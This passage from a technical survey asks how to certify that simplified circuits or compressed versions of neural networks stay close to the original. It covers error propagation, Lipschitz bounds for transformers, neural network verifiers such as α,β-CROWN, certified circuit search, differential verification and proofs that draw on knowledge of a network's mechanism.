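The local error must hold on the activations that the simplified network produces, which may differ from the original's. Suppose that the first layer passes on its input $x$, between 0 and 0.9, unchanged, and that the second computes

$$x + 10\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.9) - 10\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.9)$$

The two relu units cancel, so this layer also returns $x$. Suppose the circuit drops the last unit and its first layer adds 0.05. In the original network, the second layer never receives more than 0.9, and the circuit's second layer is exact for inputs up to that value. But the circuit's first layer can output 0.95, and at that input its second layer is wrong by 0.5.

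At $x = 0.9$ the network gives 0.9 and the circuit gives 1.45. The bound is $0.05 \times 1 + 0.5 = 0.55$, which equals the actual error. Measuring the second layer's error on the original network's activations would have given 0.05.

Replacing the layers in the opposite order, from last to first, gives another valid bound. It uses the local errors on the original model's activations and the gains of the simplified layers. In the example, the circuit's second layer has a gain of 11, so the bound is again $0.05 \times 11 + 0 = 0.55$. This version suits transcoders because researchers usually train them on the original model's activations. It also requires an upper limit on the transcoders' gains, which their training error does not provide.

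### What sets a layer's gain

The gain of a weight matrix, which is the most it can multiply the length of an error, is its largest singular value. Relu and tanh have a gain of 1, so the gain of a basic feedforward network is at most the product of the largest singular values of its matrices. This bound is quick to calculate but often far too large. If one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the product of the gains is 100, but the two layers together have a gain of 1. Finding the exact gain of a network is NP-hard, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, so researchers look for upper bounds instead.

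A transformer adds the output of each attention or MLP layer, called a branch, to that layer's input. This residual connection computes $x + \mathrm{branch}(x)$, so its gain can be as large as 1 plus the gain of the branch. If a branch copies its input, the residual connection doubles every error. A 12-layer transformer has 24 branches, so if each has a gain of 1, the bound on the total gain is $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

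Attention is harder to bound. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on products of their activations. Kim and colleagues prove that the head's gain is infinite if the activations can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose three tokens have the single-number activations $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = R$ and $x_3 = -R$, and the first token weights each token $j$ in proportion to $e^{x_1x_j}$. The weights are then equal and the average is 0. A small increase in $x_1$ shifts weight from $-R$ to $R$, raising the average by $(2R^2 + 1)/3$ times that increase, which is a factor of 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$.

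*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a real language model has a finite set of possible inputs, so its activations are bounded. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that when no token's activation is larger than $R$, the gain of attention grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens and weight norms of 1, the paper's formula limits the gain to 122 when $R = 1$ and about 11,000 when $R = 10$.

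### Normalisation

Most transformers normalise each token's activation before every branch. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps the inputs to attention bounded, however large the activations become. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) uses this to prove a finite bound on each layer's gain that doesn't grow with the length of the text, if we measure errors by the worst-affected token.

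However, normalisation can amplify errors. According to *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026), its gain is at most the layer's largest learned scale factor divided by the token's spread. An activation such as (100, 100, 100) is large but has no spread, so a tiny error in it could grow greatly. A small constant $\varepsilon$ in the formula prevents division by zero and limits the gain to the scale factor divided by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This limit is about 316 for a scale factor of 1 and the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$.

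The bound for the whole network depends heavily on which of these limits we can use. Suppose that everything in a branch except normalisation has a gain of 1. With the limit of 316, each of the 24 residual steps could multiply an error by 317, which gives a bound of about $10^{60}$ for the network. If we could prove that every token's spread is at least 10, each step would multiply an error by at most 1.1, and the bound would be about 10. A useful certificate for an ordinary transformer would therefore need a guaranteed minimum spread at every layer for every input in the domain.

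### Transformers trained to have a small gain

A developer can instead limit the gains during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, remove normalisation and cap the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They scale attention so that its gain stays bounded, and they replace the residual sum with a weighted average,

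$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If a block has a gain of at most 1, so does this average.

A three-layer transformer with a gain below 2, trained on a small collection of Shakespeare's text, predicted 60% of tokens correctly. On internet text, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a gain below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same size. Relaxing the caps enough to match the ordinary model raised the bound on the gain to $10^{264}$.

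For the first of these models, an error of 0.01 in the input activations changes the output by at most 0.1. For the second, the bound is $10^{262}$, which is too large to be informative. The second model's true gain may be far smaller. Its largest activation over 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that the second model operates far from the worst case.

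### Sharper estimates and their cost

Multiplying the gains of separate layers ignores how the layers fit together. LipSDP, a method from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, considers several layers at once. It uses only one fact about each neuron, which is that the slope of its nonlinear function lies between 0 and 1. If two inputs to the network change a neuron's weighted sum by $\Delta s$ and its output by $\Delta v$, then

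$$\Delta v\,(\Delta s - \Delta v) \ge 0$$

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a positive weight, adds the results, and searches for the weights that prove the smallest limit $\rho$ on the ratio of the squared output change to the squared input change. The gain is then at most $\sqrt{\rho}$. In the example above, the first layer scales its inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the second, after relu units, scales its inputs by 0.1 and 10. Inequality weights of 0.02 and 200 prove a limit of 1 on the gain instead of 100.

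Fazlyab and colleagues report bounds close to the true gain for handwritten-digit classifiers with five hidden layers. They estimated the true gain from the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. For relu networks, that norm is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true gain only if some input activates every unit at once. For example, the function $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ equals $x$ and has a gain of 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. The reported bounds are still valid, but they may be less tight than they appear in this comparison.

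The method's running time grows much faster than the width of the layer. With one weight per neuron, a single hidden layer of 500 neurons took 5 seconds and one of 3,000 took 12 minutes. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in a similar time by splitting it into groups of five layers and multiplying the groups' gains, which loses some accuracy.

They also proposed a version that includes relations between pairs of neurons, to make the bound more accurate. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) later showed that this version is wrong. For a small network that approximates a cosine and has a true gain of about 1, it can return a bound arbitrarily close to zero. A certificate based on it could therefore have understated the error by any factor.

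Later methods are faster than LipSDP. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes ECLipsE, which gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and EP-LipSDP, which gives the same optimal bound as LipSDP by solving an easier problem. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) tightens the estimate further by considering only inputs in a chosen region. These methods require nonlinear functions with limited slopes, so they do not apply directly to attention, which multiplies activations by one another.

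For attention, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a bound that depends on how a head distributes its attention. Near an input $X$, the gain of one head is at most

$$\|W_V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,m\right)$$

Here $P$ is the table of attention weights, $A$ determines how the head scores pairs of tokens, and $W_V$ determines what it copies. The number $m$ measures how much a small change in the scores can shift the weights. It is 0.5 when two tokens share a head's attention equally, at most 0.02 when one token receives 99% of it, and 0.001 when 1,000 tokens receive equal shares. For a large image model tested on photographs, the bound was tighter than earlier ones. The bound holds near a given input, so a certificate for a wider domain would also have to limit how far the attention weights can move.

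### Why most errors stay small

Measured errors usually grow much less than these bounds allow. Arora and colleagues added random noise to the activations of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The noise started at 10% of the activation's size and shrank rapidly relative to the activations as it passed through later layers.

Their explanation is that the activations lie mostly in directions that the next weight matrix enlarges, whereas random noise spreads over all directions. Consider a matrix on 1,000 dimensions that multiplies one direction by 10 and the other 999 by 0.1. An activation of size 1 in the first direction becomes 10. Random noise of size 0.1 has only a small component in that direction and comes out with a typical size of 0.033, so the relative error falls from 10% to 0.33%. An error of the same size that points entirely in the first direction becomes 1, so the relative error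 stays at 10%, and the bound has to allow for this case.

Some layers may also correct errors. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. Reading one feature then picks up slight interference from the others, and this interference can grow exponentially over later layers. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a single extra layer can greatly reduce the interference when every feature is either on or off and only a few are on at once. By adding such a layer after each step of computation, they construct deep networks that compute reliably on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

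A function of one number shows how correction works. Let

$$c(s) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s - 0.25) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s - 0.75)$$

This function turns everything below 0.25 into 0 and everything above 0.75 into 1. If the correct value is 0 or 1, any error smaller than 0.25 disappears. But the function has a gain of 2, and 12 copies in a row have a gain of 4,096, because errors near $s = 0.5$ double each time. The figure of 4,096 is exact, so a better estimate of the gain cannot help. A certificate would instead have to prove that the original activations stay close to 0 or 1 and that each local error stays below 0.25.

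It is unclear how much trained networks rely on such correction. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence of it, experiments on GPT-2 in which small changes to an activation barely affected the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found this insensitivity around activations that the model produces, but not around artificial ones built from SAE features. A simplified network that produces slightly unnatural activations might therefore lose some of this protection.

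### Errors that are not random

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction changed GPT-2's next-token probabilities much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, which confirmed an earlier finding. If the reconstruction error acted like random noise, later layers would probably weaken it.

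Interpretability researchers first saw this as a fault of SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim argue that the comparison was unfair, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They generated random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations, and moved GPT-2's activations along the difference between two such vectors. These changes did about as much damage as SAE errors of the same size, although the results varied considerably from layer to layer. SAE errors are thus about as harmful as other errors in the directions that the model uses, and they looked worse because noise spread evenly over all directions does unusually little damage.

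The VGG-19 experiment tested noise stability with evenly spread noise, so its result may be too optimistic about the errors of a dictionary. SAE errors are also partly systematic. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector. Systematic errors from different layers may point the same way. If 12 layers with gain 1 each add an error of 0.01 in an independent random direction, the total is typically about 0.035. If all the errors point the same way, the total is 0.12, which equals the bound.

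The size of a local error can also be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, its activations. These SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs but change the output less. When they moved the activation along the error direction, the output stayed almost the same up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. The typical distance between two activations was 82. A bound that uses only the size of each local error would rank these SAEs below ordinary ones.

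Average growth can be modest even for non-random errors. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) found that a reconstruction error at layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B grew 1.44-fold by the final block.

### Compression with errors that are random by design

Some compression methods choose at random what to keep, so their errors behave like noise. The simplest example in Arora and colleagues' paper is a linear classifier, which multiplies an input $u$ by a list of weights $c$, both of size 1. For a chosen tolerance $\gamma$, the method keeps each weight $c_i$ with probability $8c_i^2/\gamma^2$ (or always, if this exceeds 1). It divides each kept weight by the probability of keeping it, so the output is correct on average.

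The expected number of surviving weights is at most $8/\gamma^2$. For a tolerance of $\gamma = 0.1$, about 800 weights remain even if the classifier started with a million. For any input chosen in advance, the variance of the error is at most $\gamma^2/8$, so the error stays below $\gamma$ with a probability of at least 7/8. A coreset is a small weighted sample used in place of a larger set. *Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds* (2018) applies this kind of importance sampling to whole networks and uses data to decide which weights matter.

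These guarantees are statistical, and the worst-case error can be much larger. If the million weights in the example are equal in size, the compressed list differs from the original by a vector of size about 35. An input of size 1 that points along this vector would produce an error of about 35, which is 350 times the tolerance. An adversary who saw the compressed weights could easily find that input.

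For deep networks, Arora and colleagues replace each weight matrix with a combination of random matrices, which spreads the error evenly over all directions. They prove that, with high probability, the compressed network's output stays within a chosen percentage of the original on every training example. The number of parameters required depends on measured noise stability instead of the product of the gains. They estimate that most of the later layers they list for VGG-19 need 1% to 3% of their parameters, while two early layers would need more than four times their current number.

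Those estimates leave out constants and factors that depend on depth. In the theorem's version for fully connected networks, the omitted factors exceed 25,000 for 19 layers, more than enough to cancel the savings. The guarantee also covers only the training examples, and Arora and colleagues leave extending it to all inputs for future work. Such compressed networks also have a drawback as explanations, because the random draw partly determines which weights are kept. A second run on the linear classifier with a million equal weights would keep 800 almost entirely different weights, with the same guarantee.

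## Can a verifier certify a circuit directly?

A verifier tracks a set of inputs through the network's actual weights and computes bounds on the outputs, instead of reducing each layer to a gain. Hadad and colleagues have used one to certify circuits in small image classifiers, which took minutes per circuit.

### From a set of inputs to a set of outputs

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it combines the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. This takes little compute, but it discards every relation between neurons. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and 1, and let one layer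 compute $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both results lie between $-2$ and 2. If the next layer adds them, the method computes limits of $-4$ and 4, although the sum is $2x_1$ and stays between $-2$ and 2.

Linear bound propagation keeps such relations. It limits each neuron by linear functions of the network's input instead of by two numbers. Weighted sums need no approximation, and neither does a relu unit whose input cannot change sign. If the input $s$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the method encloses the unit between two straight lines:

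$$\lambda s \le \mathrm{relu}(s) \le \frac{u}{u-l}(s-l)$$

The slope $\lambda$ can be any number from 0 to 1, and a verifier can tune it separately for each unit to tighten the final bound.

These bounds always contain the true outputs, so any property that they prove is true. When they are too wide to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem into cases. It may cut the input domain in two, or treat a unit's "on" and "off" states separately, and then compute new bounds for each case. This procedure, called branch and bound, continues until the verifier proves every case, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. With $k$ units that can switch, there may be up to $2^k$ cases. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, processes thousands of them at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

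### Why the network and circuit must share an input

Suppose a two-unit network computes $f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + 10\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.9)$ on $[0, 1]$, and the circuit computes $f_C(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x)$. If we bound the two separately, the network's output lies between 0 and 2 and the circuit's between 0 and 1. These ranges allow a difference of 2, but that would require the network to receive $x = 1$ and the circuit to receive $x = 0$, and both always receive the same input.

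Linear bounds in the shared input rule this out. The input to the second unit ranges from $-0.9$ to 0.1, so the upper line gives $10\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.9) \le x$. The network's output therefore lies between $x$ and $2x$, while the circuit's output is $x$. Their difference lies between 0 and $x$, so it is at most 1, which is the true error.

Splitting becomes necessary if we add and discard the third unit, $-10\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.9)$, which cancels the second. The true error is then zero, but the verifier encloses each unit between its own pair of lines. Even with the best slope, $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound on the error is 0.9. Cutting the interval at $x = 0.9$ reduces the bound to zero on both pieces, because both units are off below the cut, and above it they are linear and cancel.

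Hadad and colleagues use a "siamese encoding" to make this comparison with an ordinary verifier. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one network with twice as many outputs. The copy keeps the discarded activations fixed at their patch values. The verifier must then prove that matching outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ over the input domain.

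For patching robustness, the circuit half receives a fixed image $x$, and the full-network half receives an image $z$ that varies over a neighbourhood. The network's activations on $z$ replace those of the components left out of the circuit. The verifier checks that the circuit's output stays within $\delta$ of the network's output on $x$ for every $z$ in the neighbourhood. A version with three branches also varies the circuit's input and certifies both properties together.

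### Searching for certified circuits

The search starts with the whole network and goes through the components from the last layer to the first. It removes a component if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the tolerance, and otherwise keeps it. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with a test on sample images instead of the proof.

The experiments used four networks. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from an image of the runway. The components are neurons in the digit network. In the others, they are convolutional filters, which detect small patterns across an image. Each classifier circuit has to work for three test images of one class and for every image within a small distance of any of them, which for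 digits means changing each input value by up to 0.01. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per network, with zero as the patch.

| Task | Components in network | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Size, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
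| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

(The digit network has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons, which add up to 34, although the paper sometimes gives the total as 31.)

All the certified circuits are robust, since the search never removes a component without a proof. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so in these networks a few extra components are enough to turn a circuit that usually fails into one that cannot fail within the neighbourhood. However, the sampled search is a lenient baseline, because it tested each circuit on only the three original images. Testing perturbed images as well would have caught some of the failures. The robustness figures also exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

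The tolerances are generous. The digit and photograph circuits may be off by up to 2 logits, and the traffic-sign circuits by up to 5. In the classifiers, the limit applies only to the logit of the correct class, so the other logits can change by any amount and the circuit may choose a different class. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten digit logits to stay within 4, the certified circuits grew to 28.1 of the 34 neurons. In the three convolutional networks, only filters could be removed, so the dense layers after them stay intact.

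Wider neighbourhoods also make the circuits larger. If each input value can change by up to 0.05, none of the sampled digit circuits is robust, and the certified ones keep 28.75 neurons on average. With a perfect verifier, the search would keep at most 25, because only one of the ten output neurons affects the logit being checked and the other nine could be dropped. The extra neurons probably remain because the verifier was limited to 45 seconds per query and could not finish some of the proofs. A certified circuit may therefore include components it does not need.

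The results for patching robustness follow the same pattern.

| Task | Size and robustness, zero patch | Size and robustness, average patch | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

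On MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than those that passed only a single patch, because certification patches the discarded neurons with their activations on images close to $x$. These are nearly the values that the neurons have on $x$, whereas a patch of zero can change them a great deal. If the neighbourhood contained only $x$, the patch would restore every discarded activation exactly, and a circuit with no components would pass. Something close to this happened once in a related experiment, where the search removed every component and Hadad and colleagues excluded the empty circuit from their results. A patching certificate is therefore a strict test only if its neighbourhood is wide enough for the discarded activations to vary substantially. The verifier did not determine whether 31% of the CIFAR-10 circuits found with ordinary patches were robust, and the percentages omit these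 circuits.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A search that removes one component at a time may stop too early. Suppose we apply it to the three-unit example with a tolerance of 0.5. Removing either of the cancelling units alone causes an error of 1, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would cause no error.

Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network on two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six with $\oplus$ and outputs $x_2$, because the other terms cancel. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

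| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six: the first is necessary, the last is not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | The first, second and third |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | The second and fourth |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | The first alone |

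Stronger kinds of minimality generally require more proofs. For a network with $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with about $\log_2 n$ proofs. One pass of the greedy search needs $n$ proofs. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit and takes up to about $n^2/2$ proofs.

A single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Monotonicity can fail with a fixed patch. In the three-unit example, the circuit with only $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is exact, but adding just one of the cancelling units creates an error of 1.

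Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic when the certificate covers input and patching robustness together and two conditions hold. First, the inputs that supply the patches must include every input the circuit runs on. Second, any combination of activations that components take on different inputs must also occur on some single input. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces its patched value with the value it computes, which the patches already covered in combination with all the others. The larger circuit can't produce any output that the smaller one couldn't, so its worst error is no larger.

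The condition on mixtures is hard to satisfy. The two cancelling units always have equal activations, so no single input sets one to 0 and the other to 0.1. In real networks, many neurons respond to the same features, and their activations are similarly linked. The experiments take all the patched values from one image at a time, which does not guarantee that the condition holds.

When faithfulness is monotonic, one can also show that no smaller circuit exists. A group of components is a blocking set if removing it from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit contains at least one member of every blocking set, so none can be smaller than the smallest collection that includes a member of each known blocking set. If the verifier certifies this collection as a faithful circuit, it has the smallest possible size.

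This lower limit on circuit size plays the same role as the next Hankel singular value in a linear system, which limits how accurate any model of a given size can be. The singular values come from one matrix calculation, but Hadad and colleagues had to run thousands of verification queries per image to test every group of up to three neurons in the digit network. No certified circuit was smaller than the lower limit, and some matched it.

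### How hard the problem is in general

Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that verifying relu networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount. The proof translates logical formulas into networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe test problems built this way. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether any input produces a certain output then amounts to deciding whether the formula has a solution. A method that verified every relu network in polynomial time would therefore also solve all such formulas in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do.

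Comparing two networks is no easier. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that proving that two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other is coNP-complete, so deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. They prove that it is also coNP-complete to show that two networks always choose the same class.

Finding a circuit also requires searching over subsets of components. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of this search are intractable too. They also introduced quasi-minimal circuits, which are much easier to find. These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular trained network may be far easier. A proof can also use an explanation of how the network works, as the proofs by Gross and colleagues do.

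### Tracking the difference layer by layer

The siamese encoding gives an ordinary verifier two largely identical networks, but the verifier approximates the units in each network separately. The approximation errors build up in both networks before the final comparison. Differential verification instead bounds the difference between the two networks at every layer.

Let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations of the two networks at one layer, and let $W$ and $W'$ be the weights that follow. The difference between their weighted sums is

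$$Wh - W'h' = W(h - h') + (W - W')h'$$

A circuit has the same weights as its network in the components it keeps, so the second term is zero there. New differences arise only where the circuit drops a component, and they then propagate through the remaining layers. ReLU units can't enlarge these differences, because their gain is at most 1.

*ReluDiff* (2020), by Paulsen and colleagues, pairs the neurons of two networks and bounds their differences in this way. *NeuroDiff* (2020) refines the method and gives an example with two small networks. Bounding each network separately gives a range of $-21.83$ to $21.12$ for the difference between their outputs, and tracking the difference narrows this to $-3.11$ to $2.56$.

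Two identical copies of a network make a good test, because the true difference between their outputs is zero. In an example from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), analyzing the copies separately bounds the difference only between $-1$ and 1, while differential analysis gives exactly 0. Nearly the same problem arises in the certified search for digit circuits when the candidate for removal is an output neuron that doesn't affect the checked logit.

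Teuber and colleagues apply the idea to zonotopes, which represent each activation as a fixed value plus multiples of shared variables that range from $-1$ to 1. Their tool was typically more than ten times as fast as its competitors at proving that two networks' outputs stay close, in eight of nine comparisons. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, its median speedup over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold. A pruned network closely resembles a circuit because both keep only part of the original network. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, so a differential verifier might certify their circuits faster or over wider neighbourhoods.

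The speedup disappears when the aim is to prove that two networks always choose the same class. Near the boundary between two classes, the top two logits are almost equal, so even a tiny difference between the networks can change the choice, and a tight bound on that difference is of little use. Teuber and colleagues propose requiring agreement only where the original network is confident. For this property, their tool certified 327% more cases than α,β-CROWN. The same restriction would suit circuits, because their behaviour near a boundary often matters less than their behaviour on clear cases.

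### Merging neurons instead of deleting them

Another way to simplify a network is to merge similar neurons. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020), Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz do this so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. For example, they could replace $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5)$ with $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$. On $[0, 1]$ the replacement never exceeds 2, which proves that the original doesn't either. The replacement can't prove a limit of 1.6, because it gives 1.8 at $x = 0.9$. The original gives only 1.3 there, so the method splits the merged neuron and tries again. This abstraction only bounds the original's output from above, and a certificate of closeness would also need a bound from below.

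Approximate bisimulation directly bounds the difference between two networks' outputs. In Prabhakar's version, neurons with identical incoming weights and biases can be merged without changing the output, and the theory bounds the error from merging neurons that are only similar. Xiang and co-authors join the original and compressed networks into one, much as in the siamese encoding, and compute how far apart the outputs can be. A merged neuron is useful for an explanation only if the neurons it replaces have a common role, which similar weights do not guarantee.

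*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan et al., 2025) uses abstract networks to explain single decisions. The method searches for a small set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the predicted class however the other features vary. The proofs take less computation because they use a smaller network whose possible outputs enclose the original's, so any explanation certified on the smaller network also holds for the original. If the explanation contains too many features, the method refines the smaller network and continues. It identifies sufficient inputs, such as pixels, but not the network components that process them.

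### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives a rough idea of how large a network verifiers can handle. The largest network that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2025 is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks let only one pixel change. The number of inputs that can vary often matters as much as the number of parameters. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Another has image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers, but only five inputs.

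The transformers that classify ordinary images are much smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step once training ends, instead of layer normalisation. The tools did not necessarily solve the tasks for every network on the list. On the main track, which excludes VGG-16 and these small transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and refuted 1,082.

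Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 incorrect or unsupported answers, 55 of them from a tool based on sampling. The organisers also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but failed on another because of rounding. A certificate for a circuit is only as reliable as the verifier that produces it, and a strict certificate has to allow for rounding.

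Memory is another obstacle, because standard verifiers must fit the weights and linear bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided both between two GPUs, which cut the peak memory for a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. For deeper networks, this method falls back on intervals in some layers, and in a six-layer network the bounds changed by up to 792. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34% to 39%. But during branch and bound, the tuned slopes take up more memory than the weights, so this saving doesn't remove the main limit.

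Verification now partly extends to language models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the attention weights of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) under small changes to the vectors that represent the input tokens. They describe the possible activations with polynomials in shared variables, which can represent the products inside attention more accurately than straight lines can. They also use the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a head has three weights, in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two to be equal. But the lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

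In one test, Zhang and colleagues examined two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words. For each of 60 sentences, they tried to certify that the token receiving the most attention would not change if each entry of the token vectors moved by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on every sentence for one head and on only one sentence for the other. When the entries could move by up to 0.002, they could not certify either head on any sentence.

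These neighbourhoods contain no text other than the original, because their radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest different token. In an image classifier, by contrast, a small neighbourhood contains many slightly different images. A certificate for a language behaviour would have to cover many separate texts, which a neighbourhood around one text does not do.

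For the whole of GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues report that the predicted next token still ranks above the 19 next-highest tokens on 45 of 50 test inputs at a radius of 0.002. It ranks above the entire vocabulary on 20. Unlike the first-layer results, these depend on an error estimate from random samples, which they double for safety. Attacks found no counterexample, but the doubled estimate is still not a worst-case bound. On a version with 355 million parameters, they certified the most-attended token in the second layer in 41% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input. All these results concern the stability of GPT-2 itself and don't bound how far a circuit's output can be from the model's.

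## Can knowledge of the mechanism make a proof short enough to compute?

A verifier doesn't use any information about what a network's weights are for. Researchers who know how the network works may be able to rule out most cases in advance, which leaves a much shorter calculation. Gross and colleagues tested this idea on their small transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their proofs bound accuracy rather than the error of a simplified network. Later work on a different task bounds that error as an intermediate step.

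### A theorem and a calculation

Each proof has two parts. One is a computation $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network of this design,

$$C(\text{weights}) \le \text{accuracy}$$

The argument is general, so people need to write it only once. A computer then runs $C$ on a particular network's weights to get a guarantee for that network. The list of weights alone is longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in $C$.

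A computation that always returns zero takes no work but proves nothing about the network's accuracy. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ operations. Useful proofs lie between these extremes, and an explanation helps by showing which details a shorter computation can ignore.

A valid proof has to assume the worst about whatever it ignores, which amounts to a pessimal ablation. If the network gives the right answer even with the most harmful values in the ignored parts, it also gives the right answer with the real values. If not, the proof counts the input as an error, even though the real network may get it right. The bound therefore still holds when the explanation is mistaken, though it may be too loose to be useful.

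### How the networks find the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The networks average 99.92% accuracy over all inputs. Each network has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, with no MLP layer, normalisation or biases.

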